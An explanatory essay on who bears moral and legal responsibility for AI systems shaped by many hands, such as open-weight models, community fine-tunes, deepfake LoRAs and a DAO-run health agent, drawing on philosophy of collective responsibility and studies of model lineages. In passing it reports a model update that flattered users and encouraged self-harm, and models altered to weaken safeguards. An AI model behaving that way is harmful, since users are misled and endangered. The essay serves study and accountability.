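# Responsibility for AI systems shaped or governed by many people

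## What it means to be responsible for a system many people shaped

Most AI systems in everyday use come from a company that trained the model, runs it and charges for it, so a person harmed by the system at least knows whom to complain to. Some systems have no such company. In some cases, strangers download a published model, alter it and publish the result, which others then alter again. In other cases, groups of investors vote online on what an AI agent should do next. Who is responsible for such a system is partly a legal question and partly an older philosophical one about how to blame companies, committees and crowds for things that no single member did.

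In an invented case, a man who takes blood thinners after a heart operation asks a chatbot whether he still needs them. The chatbot replies that he can stop, and recommends a herbal remedy. He stops, and three weeks later he has a stroke. We can keep these events fixed and vary the people and decisions behind the chatbot.

Suppose the model is open-weight. A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually keep the weights on their own machines, but the developer of an open-weight model puts them online for anyone to download, run and alter. The man's nephew downloaded this one and set it up on the family computer without the developer's knowledge.

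Or suppose it is a community fine-tune. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on chosen data, which changes its weights and behavior at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. A hobbyist fine-tuned the developer's model on several thousand posts about natural remedies from an online forum. Someone else blended the result with another model, and a third person compressed the blend to fit on a home computer. Each of these altered models is called a model variant, and the nephew downloaded the last one.

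Finally, suppose the family downloaded nothing and the man subscribes to an AI health adviser. The adviser is an agent, which is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) runs it. A DAO is a group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single one can rewrite it. People usually get one vote for each governance token they hold. They can buy and sell these tokens, and someone who sells them all can no longer vote. Two months before the stroke, the token holders voted to replace the agent's cautious instructions with ones calling for direct answers.

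### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible for the stroke may be asking about causal, moral or prospective responsibility, which Collins distinguishes in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, or about legal liability.

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. In Collins's example, a storm is causally responsible for a fallen power line. In the fine-tune version, a forum member who truthfully wrote that ginger tea had settled her stomach may also be causally responsible. Her post may have made the model slightly more likely to recommend herbal remedies, but she did nothing wrong.

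Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Suppose the hobbyist ran some test questions before publishing the model, saw that the model's answers discouraged people from taking their prescribed medication, and published it anyway. The hobbyist helped cause the stroke and deserves blame for it.

Prospective responsibility looks ahead: it is a duty to bring something about, or prevent it, from now on. The people who run the website that hosts the file may have had no reason to suspect it. Once a doctor writes in to report the stroke, they have a duty to take the file down or put a warning on it, though they are not to blame for what has already happened. The hobbyist may be in the opposite position. Thousands of people have copied the file onto their own machines, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the hobbyist can be to blame for the stroke and still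 have no duty to recall those copies. (A duty to publish a warning is another matter.)

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse it with responsibility in general. If a token holder read the proposal, voted no and lost, nobody could sensibly blame her for the new instructions. But she might still have to pay part of the man's medical bills if a court held all members of the DAO jointly liable for its debts.

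Collins notes the usual assumption that a person who deserves blame has failed in a duty they already had at the time. This link between blame and duty helps in practice, because it means that anyone who accuses the developer of the open-weight model should be able to name what the developer ought to have done before the nephew downloaded the file. It isn't enough to say that the developer made the model, since that only identifies a cause.

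### Who can bear blame at all

In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List treats three conditions as each necessary, and together sufficient, for being fit to be held responsible.

Moral agency is the most demanding of these conditions. The candidate must be an intentional agent, with something like beliefs and goals that it acts on, and must also be able to judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgments. Many animals are intentional agents but cannot make moral judgments. Relevant information means that the candidate knows, or can reasonably find out, what it needs to assess its choices morally. Free choice means that it has the freedom and control it needs to make those choices.

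The nephew clearly has moral agency, and nobody forced him to install anything. Whether he had the relevant information depends on details such as whether the download page warned about medical questions. A token holder who bought in a week after the vote took no part in choosing the instructions, though she could perhaps have proposed reversing them. List intends the conditions to apply to groups too, and separate tests are needed to determine whether a DAO or a loose crowd of fine-tuners could meet them.

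List sees no conceptual reason why sophisticated future robots could not meet the conditions for responsibility. But if a model met them, that alone would not absolve the people around it. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that a model may be a causal actor, even an autonomous one, without being the sole author of its acts, because its judgment comes from the people behind its training data, the raters who compared its answers, the drafters of its principles and whoever chose the limits that its tests check. Singhal would hold those people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which is close to asking how fully each of them met List's conditions on information and choice.

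### The problem of many hands

Even when every contributor to a system is a competent adult, it can be very hard to identify who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and his treatment of it is the standard one. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) started from the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole body, both distort the idea of responsibility. A community fine-tune has no one at the top, so the first response isn't available.

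Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computing. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she warned in 1996 of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers: many hands, the habit of dismissing errors as inevitable "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership without accepting liability. All four could arise in the stroke case, and the last could take a new form if an open-weight developer also gave up control of the copies.

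Singhal thinks trained models make the problem worse because they combine many people's contributions in a single artifact. In most institutions, a serious decision passes through several people who can catch each other's mistakes, but one skewed source of training data can affect every deployment of a model at once unless something downstream catches the error. Singhal writes mainly about the largest developers and their safety policies. Open weights let more people shape a model after release, and those people may not know what earlier contributors did.

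Thompson's own answer was to keep looking for responsible individuals and to be stricter about excuses. To hold someone responsible, Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The ordinary test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. Under this test, people can excuse themselves by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The person who compressed the model could plausibly say this, since popular models attract many people willing to do the job. Thompson replies that if the excuse clears one person, it also clears each of the alternatives, leaving nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient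 act been present.

That repairs the test for causes, but passing the test only makes a person open to blame. How much blame follows depends on what the person knew and could have done instead. Thompson holds executives responsible even for a blunder they didn't foresee, if they should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. By that standard the hobbyist would be open to blame even without having seen the bad test replies, because a health model trained on posts about natural remedies will predictably give foolish answers about prescription drugs. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, since it is much easier to say who published a health model without testing it on a single question about medication than to say who caused "the stroke".

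### When the blame does not add up

Thompson concedes that this method has limits. Even after an investigator has found every individual fault and weighed it fairly, the harm can look far larger than the faults combined. This is a responsibility gap, in which less blame can be assigned for a harm than seems fitting.

List takes an example from Philip Pettit, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water rushed in and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, had been asleep in his cabin. An official inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the company, and an inquest jury decided that the victims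 had been unlawfully killed.

Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported how the case ended in 1990. The charges rested on the claim that there was an "obvious" risk of the ship sailing with its doors open. The judge told the jury that the risk "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them", and that the evidence was not enough to convict the company or five of the individuals. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun. The captain's lawyer said his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

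Another reason for the company's acquittal was that no one person there was in charge of safety. English law at the time allowed a court to convict a company of manslaughter only if an individual senior enough to embody the company was guilty. The more loosely a company spread its duties, the better its chances in court, so a similar rule would do very little against a DAO.

The trial shows a gap in legal liability, which does not by itself establish a gap in moral responsibility. Evidence too weak for a manslaughter conviction may still be enough for blame, and a man who sleeps through the one task that keeps the sea out has surely done something wrong. A moral gap is still plausible, because 193 deaths are out of proportion to an ordinary fault like oversleeping, and the worst failing the inquiry found seemed to belong to the company as a whole.

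Collins says a gap in blame can arise in two ways. Either nobody did anything blameworthy, or some people did but their combined blame is too small for the harm. The fine-tune version of the stroke case could easily be the second kind, with a hobbyist, a blender and a compressor who were each a bit careless.

Even when no one is to blame, someone may still have a duty to act. Gaps in duty take several forms. The party that people expect to act may be unable to, like the developer who has no way to reach the copies. Someone else may be able to act, but with no good reason why the duty should fall to them. This may be true of a security researcher who happens to know how to block the agent. Or someone may be able to act and have a duty to, but fail to do so, which raises the question of whether others must act instead.

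List believes that some groups can bear responsibility of their own, but he argues that gaps in blame don't prove it. Even if holding only individuals responsible sometimes leaves gaps, and even if those gaps are undesirable, it does not follow that groups can be responsible. Some harms may just leave a gap. He imagines a freak stampede in a town center, where unforeseeable foot traffic injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. No one is to blame, and the pedestrians are far too unorganized to be held responsible as a group. List also reports a friendly amendment from fellow philosopher Hein Duijf, who holds that a troubling gap is some evidence that a theory of responsibility needs revising, but that the revision could just as well be a stricter standard for individuals.

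We also have reason to distrust the feeling that somebody must be to blame. Collins cites psychological experiments in which people were more likely to call an outcome intentional when it was bad than when it was neutral, and suggests that people who see an outcome this way can easily go on to pick a culprit. The man's family and anyone who investigates on their behalf will feel inclined to do the same.

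Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether groups are moral agents. Either way, a court can fine an organization, and individuals will bear the cost. His argument works for an organization that has money and officers who must respond. It works less well for the people behind the fine-tune, who have no common account for a court to fine.

Anyone settling a case like the stroke should therefore start by tracing who contributed what to the model, its variants and its harness, since nobody deserves blame for a reply they did nothing to shape. The next step is to ask whether the contributors or token holders form a group that can itself bear blame and, where votes steer the system, who really controls the votes. Each participant's share, including that of the developer who released the weights, can be worked out only after that. The law needs separate treatment because its rules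 on modified models and on members of decentralized organizations can apply to people whom a moral inquiry has cleared. Botto, an AI artist that token holders govern, is a real system on which to test these steps. In the hardest cases, no one can find a responsible person or no one can stop the system. These cases are the best argument for organizing a group, before anything goes wrong, so that somebody has to answer for the harm.

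## Trace who contributed what

The nephew who installed the health chatbot can probably name only one contributor, the account he downloaded it from. That account belongs to the person who compressed the model, who may have done less to cause the stroke than anyone else involved. An investigator has to work backward from the file to find the others.

An investigator first identifies the exact system that did the harm: the weights file and its version, plus the instructions and settings in force on the day. Saving copies early helps, because an uploader can edit or delete a model's page. The investigator then finds out which models the file came from. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets uploaders tag a model with its parent, the model they altered to make it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw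 family trees from the site's 1.86 million models.

One of their trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 further models, many of them by outside developers. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's original. Five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations, compressed copies that run on smaller machines. Developers built further models from only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, but the tree still reached five generations.

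A merged model has two or more parent models, so the chain splits at the merge. In the stroke chatbot's case, someone merged the hobbyist's fine-tune with another model. The bad advice about medication could have come from either model, so the investigator has to trace both.

### Roles and what to record

Ten roles cover most cases, though one person may fill several. In the stroke case, the nephew is the operator and the man who asked about his blood thinners is the user.

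| Role | What they do | What they may know | What they can change | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Gathers text or images for training | Where the material came from | What goes into the collection | Payment, credit or nothing |
| Base developer | Trains the original model | Results of its own tests | Training, safeguards, whether to release | Reputation, customers for other products |
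| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further | The new data and its purpose | The data, the tests, whether to publish | Followers, tips, a tool for their own use |
| Merger | Blends two or more models | Often only what the parents' pages say | Which models to blend, testing the result | Attention, a better model |
| Repackager | Compresses or converts a model | Often only what the parent's page says | Which models to convert, which warnings to pass on | Downloads |
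| Requester | Asks or pays for a model variant | What they want it for | The request | The variant |
| Harness author | Writes the instructions and connects the tools | What the agent can reach | Permissions and limits | Users, fees |
| Host | Stores and distributes models | Uploads, tags, complaints | Site rules, search, removal | Traffic, fees |
| Operator | Runs the system | Settings and logs | Settings, the off switch | Income, convenience |
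| User | Gives prompts and acts on the output | Their own purpose | The prompt, what they do with the answer | The answer |

For each link, the investigator should write down what the person did, what they knew, what they could have changed and what they gained. Their actions determine their causal responsibility. Their knowledge and options are the facts needed to apply List's conditions on information and free choice, and Thompson's rule about ignorance and compulsion. Their gain helps show why they took part and whether they had a motive for not looking too closely, though profiting from a model doesn't make someone more of a cause of what it did.

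Every entry also needs a date, since people's options change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own machines, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that has over 3 million downloads a month and that nobody can take back. The developer of an open-weight model can change many things before release but very few afterward.

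What a contributor knew is usually the hardest entry to fill in. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image-generating models out of personal interest. They said they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe, and they were unsure how responsibility was divided between themselves and the people before and after them in the chain. They often relied on their own judgment and on feedback from their audience. Twelve shared models on private Discord servers (closed chat groups), and six of those listed no other outlet. The sample is too small to estimate proportions, but it shows that some links in the chain will never appear on a public page.

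### Six layers to check

A model's family tree records little besides changes to the weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines, and found that members depend heavily on shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and software for running models. None of these is a model's parent, so the people who built them are easy to overlook.

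For a wider search, Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, offer a useful checklist. They divide a decentralized AI system into six layers, and at each one we can ask who is in control:

- Model: who controls the weights? Anyone can download Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.
- Training: who trained or fine-tuned it? The company Prime Intellect trained part of INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on a worldwide network of machines that anyone could join.
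- Compute: where does it run? On Akash, a decentralized market for computing power, anyone can offer or rent processors without a contract between the two sides.
- Harness: who wrote the instructions and connected the tools? OpenClaw is an open-source harness that anyone can copy, change and run.
- Identity: who is the agent, and for whom does it act? On Spore.fun, an agent creates offspring automatically once its own digital token reaches a certain market value, so no person decides that a particular new agent should exist.
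- Ownership: who can change the rules or switch it off? With Botto, the AI artist, that power lies at least partly with token holders.

For the health adviser run by a DAO, the important layers are the harness and ownership, because token holders voted to replace the cautious instructions. Hu and Rong think a deployed agent's behavior depends mainly on its harness. That fits the adviser, but it would mislead anyone investigating the community fine-tune, where the herbal remedies were in the weights and the harness may have been nearly empty.

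Hu and Rong worry that a little decentralization at each of several layers can add up to a system with nobody to hold responsible. Their checklist can also help investigators, because a single centralized layer may be enough to find somebody. An agent with anonymous token holders may still rent its machines from an ordinary cloud company, which has a record of the customer. Investigators should act quickly, though, because the agent's operators can move it to a market like Akash when under pressure.

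### A deepfake model, link by link

Civitai is a popular site for sharing models that generate images. Uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity" to show that it makes deepfakes of a particular real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models with this tag, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since Civitai launched in November 2022. They also looked closely at 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% of these depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

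Suppose someone uses one of these models to make a fake sexual picture of such a woman, and posts it. This person is the easiest to find and may well deserve the most blame, because they typed the prompt and knew exactly what the picture showed. But an investigator who stops at the user leaves the model online for everyone else. The average Celebrity model had about 430 downloads, and each copy can produce any number of pictures. Nobody knows how many pictures these copies have produced. Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads but, for ethical reasons, generated no images.

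The fine-tuner comes one step earlier. About 80% of the Celebrity models are tagged LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing power and trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuners usually name the model after the person it depicts, so they can hardly claim not to know who that is. They could have asked for her consent or kept the model to themselves. Their tips came to only about $1,500 for all the Celebrity models together, or roughly four cents a model.

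Someone else may have commissioned the work. Civitai lets users post "bounties", paid requests for a picture or a model. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and identified 323 that asked for deepfakes, 289 of them of women. A requester may know nothing about fine-tuning, but they choose the target and offer the money, typically a small sum.

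Civitai supplied the tag that makes these models easy to find, the currency for tips and bounties, and the rules, though its role is easy to miss because a host changes no weights and has no place in a family tree. At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, the rules prohibited suggestive depictions of real people but did not explicitly prohibit models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. On some bounties for pictures of real people, Civitai also posted a notice that only inoffensive images were allowed, with instructions for the person depicted to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found no such notice on 14% of the non-explicit deepfake bounties and 42% of the explicit ones.

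Civitai's rules changed over time. It banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, though such requests persisted, and extended its stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025. It had some means of enforcement, since it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material.

The add-on builds on a base model, often Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Uploads of Celebrity models jumped that month. Deepfakes made up 35% of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai, but 14% of those on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. The comparison is rough because the study counted only LoRAs on Civitai but included other kinds of variants on Hugging Face. Still, a gap that large suggests that the host and its community affect what people do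 with a base model. The chain should record Flux's release date and the safeguards that came with it, whether or not Black Forest Labs deserves blame for releasing it.

The woman is also part of the causal chain because of her own photographs, but like the forum member who praised ginger tea, she did nothing wrong.

### How many people are involved

"The community" is rarely a good description of who contributed. The 34,439 Celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while 1,397 accounts uploaded one each. Among requesters, the most active 20% posted about 56% of the deepfake bounties.

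The pattern is similar across open models in general. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Just 2,875 models, about one in 300, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Companies' models received about 69% of downloads up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share going to models from unaffiliated individuals rose from about 17% to 39%.

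Repackagers matter much more than their low profile suggests. One of them, lmstudio-community, mostly converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently. From August 2024 to August 2025, it had the largest share of downloads of any developer among models less than a year old, at 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese company DeepSeek at 9.6%. Together with two similar groups, it accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. When these groups drop or add a warning, the change affects a very large number of people.

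The same holds for language models that people have altered to weaken their safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 pages for such models on Hugging Face. In its data, the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of the downloads. This concentration makes it easier to find the main contributors to the overall problem, but it helps less in a single case, because the variant that did the harm may be one that hardly anyone else downloaded.

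None of these numbers is a count of people. One person can open several accounts, and a whole team can share one. Downloads are an even less direct measure. A user who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each morning may download it every time, while a million people who use the same model through a company's website may add nothing to the count. Some downloads involve no real use. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads one old Meta model as part of its software tests. They tried to correct for this by counting one download per user per day and, for many of their figures, leaving out models more than a year old.

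They also had to decide whether to credit downloads of a variant to its maker or to the developer of the base model. They regard both choices as valid and use each for different purposes. An investigator faces the same choice, so they shouldn't treat a share of downloads as a share of responsibility.

### What labels leave out

An investigator will usually find less information on a model's page the further down the chain the model is. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes a model and its risks, is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Information about training data is also disappearing at the top of the chain. Models whose developers disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and about 39%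 in 2025. In many cases, the investigator will therefore have to leave the data collector's entry blank.

Licences call for particular caution, because their restrictions often disappear as people modify models and pass them on. A licence sets the terms on which others may use a model, and some licences forbid certain uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that licences with such clauses cover 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. Laufer and colleagues found that a model and its variant had different licences in about 15% of cases, with a general drift toward looser terms. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids generating sexually explicit content and requires anyone who passes on a variant to include the licence. Variants that carry a different licence most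 often use MIT or Apache 2.0, which are standard open-source licences with no such restrictions.

Most of what remains is lost when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Developers dropped restrictive terms in 35.5% of these steps, and they kept licences written specifically for AI models, with limits on use, in only 0.4% of cases. Choosing a different licence would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

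Even a model with a correct licence label may come without the licence text or copyright notice. Permissive licences such as MIT let people do almost anything with a model, provided they pass on both. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did come with the proper documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. The notice names the rights holder, so without it an investigator may lose the easiest way to trace the developer.

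Missing terms also affect what we can say a person knew. An operator who sees "MIT" on a variant's page may honestly believe there are no limits on its use. The fine-tuner who replaced the original licence had the parent's terms available to read, so the investigator should record the two people's knowledge differently.

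## Decide whether the collective itself can be held responsible

Suppose an investigator has traced everyone who contributed to the health adviser run by a DAO. The investigator knows who drafted the proposal to replace the cautious instructions, which accounts voted for it and what the voters could have known. Each fault may be small, whether a careless draft or one of several hundred hurried votes. Before dividing the blame, the investigator has to decide whether the DAO itself is also responsible for the stroke.

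Collectivists hold that some groups can be to blame in their own right, occasionally even when no member is, while individualists hold that only people can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, most philosophers who write on the subject are still debating whether collective responsibility is possible. If a group can deserve blame, it can owe the man who had the stroke compensation or a change in its rules, even after members sell their tokens and leave. Otherwise, he has to find out which people are to blame.

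### What makes a group an agent

List developed the most detailed collectivist account with the philosopher Philip Pettit. It starts from a definition of an agent that mentions neither people nor groups. In List's version, an agent has three features:

- Representation: it has states that encode how it takes things to be, which serve as its beliefs.
- Motivation: it has states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
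- Action: it can respond to its surroundings and act on them, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

List thinks even a thermostat can count as an agent, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to reach it. A company easily qualifies because its sales forecasts serve as beliefs, its profit targets serve as goals and its staff carry out its decisions.

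Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, sets a stricter standard that requires flexibility, meaning that an agent must be able to keep pursuing its goals when circumstances change. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about how they are organized determines what they would have done if they had had a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. By contrast, a company or a club has standing procedures for making new plans. Many online communities are good at a single joint effort, so an investigator who sees one such effort should still ask whether the members have any way of deciding on the next.

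The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought all talk of group beliefs and goals was metaphorical. He argued that when we say the working class is determined to resist a law, we only mean that all or most workers are. List agrees about the working class, which is too loosely connected to be an agent. He disagrees about companies and states, because economists and political scientists routinely explain their behavior by treating them as agents with goals. If we cannot explain something's behavior without assuming that it has some property, we have a provisional reason to believe it does, which is also why physicists accept that forces exist.

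That argument holds only if we can't do without the assumption. A DAO records every vote in public, so a skeptic could try to explain its behavior by adding up the votes. To answer the skeptic, List needs and offers cases in which the group's view differs from what its members think.

Being an agent isn't enough to make a group blameworthy, since even a thermostat can count as a simple agent. The group must also meet List's conditions for responsibility, including the capacity for moral judgment. List sees no reason why an organized group couldn't meet them. Members can bring moral concerns into the group's procedures, and those procedures can give the concerns weight. Whether a particular group does this depends on its design.

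Collins accepts that a group could escape blame through bad design, because we cannot hold it morally responsible if its procedure gives members no way to raise moral reasons. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, finds that too lenient. He imagines a company, ACME, whose founders wrote its rules so that it can't consider the environment in its decisions. ACME then cuts down a forest and poisons the groundwater. The villagers who live there would hardly excuse ACME because of its rules. In Piovarchy's view, a group deserves blame when its actions express an objectionable judgment about what matters, even if it was unable to judge otherwise. He admits that not everyone shares his intuition about the villagers. Still, a DAO whose rules admit only proposals about revenue shouldn't expect those rules to count in its favor. An investigator who disagrees with Piovarchy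 can blame the people who wrote the rules.

### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

In a simplified case, the DAO has three members with equal votes, and the adviser starts with two safeguards. Its instructions are cautious, and a pharmacist reviews every answer about prescription drugs before the user sees it. Ana would drop the cautious instructions and let the model answer directly, because she expects the pharmacist to catch mistakes. Chloe would keep the cautious instructions, which she thinks are protection enough, and drop the review to save money. Ben would drop both safeguards.

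| | Give direct answers? | Drop the review? | Give direct answers without review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group is inconsistent even though every member is consistent. It has voted for direct answers, for dropping the review, and against doing both at once. If it acts on the first two votes, the adviser will give direct, unreviewed answers about blood thinners, which two of the three members think is a mistake.

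Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. Two simple ways to stay consistent are a premise-based procedure, where members vote on the separate questions and accept whatever follows, and a conclusion-based procedure, where they vote only on the final question. Mathematical results show that roughly any procedure, not just majority voting, can run into this problem if the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question.

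Ben wanted what the group ended up doing, but List gives an example in which no member does. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks that two of these conditions are met, but each rejects a different one, so all three think he isn't liable. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority in favor, so a court that votes on each condition and derives its verdict from the results (the premise-based procedure) will find him liable.

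Collectivists conclude from such cases that Quinton must be wrong about some groups, because "the court finds him liable" can't be shorthand for what most of the judges think. They also conclude that if only people who voted for a decision can share the blame for it, no judge is to blame for this verdict, so any blame it deserves must fall on the court.

### The case for blaming only people

Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, accepts the voting puzzle but not the second conclusion. He considers a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who excel in research, teaching and service. Its three members vote in the same pattern as the judges. If the committee uses the premise-based procedure, the candidate gets tenure although every member thinks she shouldn't, and a rival can complain. If it uses the conclusion-based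 procedure, she is turned down and can complain that a majority found her excellent in each area. Any procedure would leave somebody with a grievance, so it is hard to see what the committee did wrong by choosing one.

Szigeti concludes that either some individual is responsible for such a harm or no one is. He allows that the loser may be owed something, such as another chance a year later, even if no one is to blame. If people arrange their votes to avoid blame for the result, he blames each of them for doing so.

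He is right that a paradoxical result is not in itself a wrong. But a stroke is much worse than an arbitrary result in a fair contest, and the DAO did not have to choose between two grievances, because it could have kept both safeguards until the members sorted out the contradiction. Somebody failed there, but it may have been the members rather than the DAO. Ana and Chloe could both see the tally, both thought the combination was dangerous, and either could have proposed a delay. So in a group of three, the members may already bear all the blame. The collectivists have a better case when a DAO has thousands of members and passes dozens of proposals a month, because perhaps no one could reasonably have noticed that two proposals were dangerous together.

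Individualists can also argue that people take on heavier duties of care when they act through a group. Someone who rewrites the instructions of their own chatbot can reasonably ignore a one-in-ten-thousand danger, but not when rewriting them for 50,000 subscribers. Members with the authority to change the group's procedures also have a duty to fix those that fail to catch dangers. On this view, most apparent shortfalls of blame disappear once we ask who should have been maintaining the rules. Individualists add that blaming "the DAO" can help these people avoid blame themselves.

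Collectivists can accept all of this. List holds members responsible for knowingly and voluntarily carrying out a group's decisions, authorizing them or designing the organization. He denies only that their shares must add up to the group's whole responsibility. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox gives the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many people made mistakes, but each person's culpability may have been very small. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state, as a group, was fully culpable.

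Blaming a group does not necessarily mean blaming the members who opposed its decision. Virginia Held wrote in 1970, in a passage that List quotes, that if an organized group is responsible for failing to do something, it does not follow that any given member is. The group is more than a list of its members because it also includes their method of deciding. A token holder who voted against the new instructions is therefore not to blame merely because the DAO is. She may still lose money if the DAO pays compensation, but this loss comes with membership and does not imply that she did anything wrong.

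Investigators can start without settling this dispute, because both sides want to find the individual faults, including failures to fix bad rules. The dispute matters only if those faults don't seem to fully explain the harm. Investigators can then ask whether the group's procedure explains it better than any member's conduct does.

### Three kinds of collective

The groups discussed so far all have a procedure for making decisions, but most of the people who shape open models have none. Collins's typology is useful for these cases because it distinguishes three kinds of collective. An agential collective, such as a company, has a procedure for deciding as a group. A teleological collective, such as the plastics lobby, has no such procedure, but its members respond to one another in pursuit of a common goal. A diffuse collective has neither a common goal nor a common way of deciding. Collins's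 example is everyone whose use of plastic feeds the Great Pacific Garbage Patch.

Collins argues that all three kinds can cause harm as groups. She borrows an account of causation from List and Peter Menzies, in which a cause is whatever makes the difference to an outcome, described at the right level of detail. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. The cause is that the card was red, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card as well. Similarly, the garbage patch would exist even if Coca-Cola had designed its bottles differently or some fishing boat had stayed in port. It would not exist without a large body of plastics users, so the group makes the difference, regardless of who is in it.

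The same test can clear a group. Collins imagines that BP's part in an oil spill depended on one employee who overstepped his role. In that case, BP as a group did not make the difference. But BP did make the difference if its oversight was so poor that a disaster was more or less bound to happen at some point.

Collins thinks blame requires a decision or intention as well as causing harm, and that a duty requires the ability to reach a decision through moral reasoning. Plastics users have no intentions as a group. A teleological collective is harder to judge, and she compares two imagined cases. In one, two organizations are cleaning up the garbage patch. One starts in the west, so the other starts in the east, and they keep adjusting to each other. Their joint cleanup is just one organization's decision plus the other's. In the other case, half of Coca-Cola's board wants to call the patch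 "regrettable" and half "deplorable", so the board settles on "awful", a word no director would have chosen alone. The board has made a decision that differs from all of its members' decisions.

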